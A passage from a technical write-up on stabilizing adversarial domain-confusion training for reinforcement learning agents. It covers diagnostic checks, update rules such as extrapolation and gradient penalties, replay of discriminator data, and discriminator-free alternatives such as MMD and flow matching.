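| Discriminator well below chance | The encoder has swapped the domains faster than the discriminator can follow | Freeze the encoder and policy, and see whether accuracy recovers with further discriminator training |
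| Discriminator almost perfect, with no response from the encoder | The reversed gradient has vanished, or λ is too small | Measure the size of the penalty gradient at the encoder |
| Nearly identical features for every frame | The encoder has collapsed | Measure the variance of the features, and test whether a probe can predict the agent's position |
| Returns that rise and fall | The adversarial cycle, or ordinary variation in PPO | Continue from the same checkpoint with and without the penalty, over several seeds, and record returns for each level |
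| Good training return but a persistently low return on unseen levels | Legacy features, or ordinary overfitting | Train a new network to copy the agent, and compare returns on unseen levels |

The designer should also record each level's share of the frames, which sets the baseline for the discriminator's accuracy.

Gradient sizes can also reveal a cycle. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tracked them separately for the model and its adversary, over 20 runs at each of three learning rates, and found no explosion or oscillation. Its adversary adjusts a set of weights instead of classifying domains, so the result does not apply to a discriminator, but the same test can be used on one. Measuring the two gradients separately matters because, in the xy game with alternating updates, the combined gradient stays almost constant in size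 while the players circle, even though each player's own gradient rises and falls.

### Slowing or damping the cycle

The simplest remedies change how the networks update. The next table shows the approximate distance from the equilibrium in the xy game after 100 updates with a step size of 0.1, starting from a distance of 1.

| Update rule | Distance after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
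| Alternating | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Runge-Kutta | 1.001 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty on y | 0.01 |

Extrapolation makes a trial step and then updates the original point with the gradient from the trial point. Gidel and colleagues prove that it converges in this game. In the digit test by Acuna and colleagues, however, extrapolation could not train at learning rates above 0.006 and did worse than ordinary gradient descent. An agent's gradients are also particularly noisy, and *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) shows that extrapolation with noisy gradients can fail to converge even in games like xy, unless the trial step and the actual update use different step sizes.

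The last row of the table adds a penalty of ½y² to the second player's loss. For a linear discriminator, this pulls the slope towards zero, so the discriminator stops pushing once the gap has closed. Mescheder and colleagues prove that gradient penalties centred on zero make GAN training converge near the equilibrium, even when the data lie on lower-dimensional surfaces. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) extends the result to a newer GAN loss. The gradient penalty that Shen and colleagues used for domain adaptation pulls the slope towards 1, and Mescheder and colleagues show that a Wasserstein GAN with such a penalty may never converge. For WAPPO, a penalty centred on zero would therefore have better theoretical support, although the flatter critic would no longer estimate the Wasserstein distance. This evidence comes from GANs, however, and too strong a penalty could weaken the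 discriminator, as in the smoothing experiment.

Spectral normalization divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. This limits the discriminator's slope and therefore the size of the gradient it passes to the encoder. But the slope can still be nonzero when the domains match, so spectral normalization should limit the cycle but may not end it.

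More discriminator steps per encoder step reduce the lag by giving the discriminator more time to learn about new states, but they do not remove the rotation. In the alternating GAN example by Mescheder and colleagues, five discriminator steps have the same effect on stability as multiplying the learning rate by √5, so the largest safe learning rate falls by a factor of about 2.2. In their analysis, training with a Wasserstein critic converges if the critic is trained to its optimum every time, but a fixed number of steps, such as WAPPO's five, does not guarantee this. In an on-policy agent, repeated steps on one batch also let the discriminator memorize frames, particularly if each of 200 levels supplies only about ten frames.

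Slower encoder updates give the discriminator the same advantage, but a lower learning rate for the whole encoder also slows the agent's learning. Reducing λ slows only the adversarial part, though it also weakens the penalty. If the first player's step in the xy game is multiplied by λ = 0.001, the value IDAAC uses on Procgen, one cycle takes about 2,000 steps instead of 63, and the growth over 100 steps is only 0.05%. Mescheder and colleagues tried giving the two players different learning rates in the GAN example, and it still did not converge. Slower updates should therefore delay the instability, but they don't guarantee that training settles.

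### Keeping the discriminator's data steady

The update rule cannot correct a misleading comparison between levels. A simple precaution is to give the discriminator the same number of frames from every level, so that changes in episode length don't shift its default prediction. This would not prevent the loop in the two-room example, where both levels already supply equal numbers of frames. The designer would also have to match the rooms, for instance by comparing only frames from the first room until the agent can reach the second in both levels. That requires a way to recognize comparable situations, which is also the difficulty with conditional alignment.

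Replaying earlier frames makes changes more gradual. If the discriminator trains on an equal mix of the latest ten batches, the second room first appears in 5% of level A's frames instead of 50%, and the best possible accuracy rises to 52.5% instead of 75%. This gives the agent some time to reach the room in level B before the penalty grows. But once the new batches fill the buffer, the full difference appears.

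The buffer must store images rather than features. Features from an older encoder may differ from current ones simply because the encoder has changed, so the discriminator could learn distinctions that no longer exist. Passing stored images through the current encoder avoids this but takes extra computation. DARL trains its discriminator on replayed images, and Li and colleagues reported good returns, but they did not test how much replay contributed. The argument for sampling equally across levels is based only on the proposed mechanism, not on experimental results.

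### Penalties without an adversary

A fixed formula for the distance between domains removes the discriminator, and with it the lag. Li and colleagues mention maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as an alternative. With a kernel k, which measures how similar two feature vectors are, it is

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 · E[k(z, w)]

where z and z′ are features from one domain, and w and w′ features from the other. A common kernel is k(z, w) = exp(−‖z − w‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards zero as they move apart. If every feature is 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, MMD² is 0.79. At a gap of 0.5 it is 0.24, and when the features match it is zero. The gradient always narrows the gap and disappears when the gap closes, so sufficiently small steps do not cause a cycle.

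The kernel's gradient is only about 0.00004 at a gap of 5, so the MMD penalty can fail to bring distant domains together unless the designer chooses a wider kernel. Comparing every pair among 200 levels would require estimating 19,900 distances, each from very few frames. In robot simulations by Cheng and colleagues, image policies did worse with MMD than without it.

MMD would not solve the problem of changes in how often the agent visits each room either. In the two-room example, let the feature be 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The agent spends half its time in the second room in level A and none in level B, so MMD² is 0.20 although the levels look the same. The encoder can still lower its loss by giving both rooms the same feature. MMD does remove the extra instability from a discriminator that is still learning.

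*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) replaces the adversary with a regression problem. A network learns which direction to move features at each point on the way from one domain to another, by minimizing the squared error between its prediction and a target direction. The paper attributes the method's stable training and fast convergence to this single objective, and reports better results than existing methods for gradual domain adaptation. But in an agent, the features and the visited states would keep changing, so the regression network could also lag behind them.

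In *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots in a simulator by rewarding a policy for behaving like an expert. They used networks trained by regression, instead of a discriminator, to estimate how common each action was in the expert's data and in the agent's own. After fine-tuning in a second simulator, their method succeeded 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 18.5% for GAIL, an imitation method that uses a discriminator. GAIL's discriminator has to follow a changing policy, as the one in a domain-confusion penalty does, but it is used to make the agent behave like an expert instead of to hide domains. The result does not show how much of the improvement came from avoiding adversarial training, because their method also learned a model of the environment, and another method without a discriminator scored only 29.1%.
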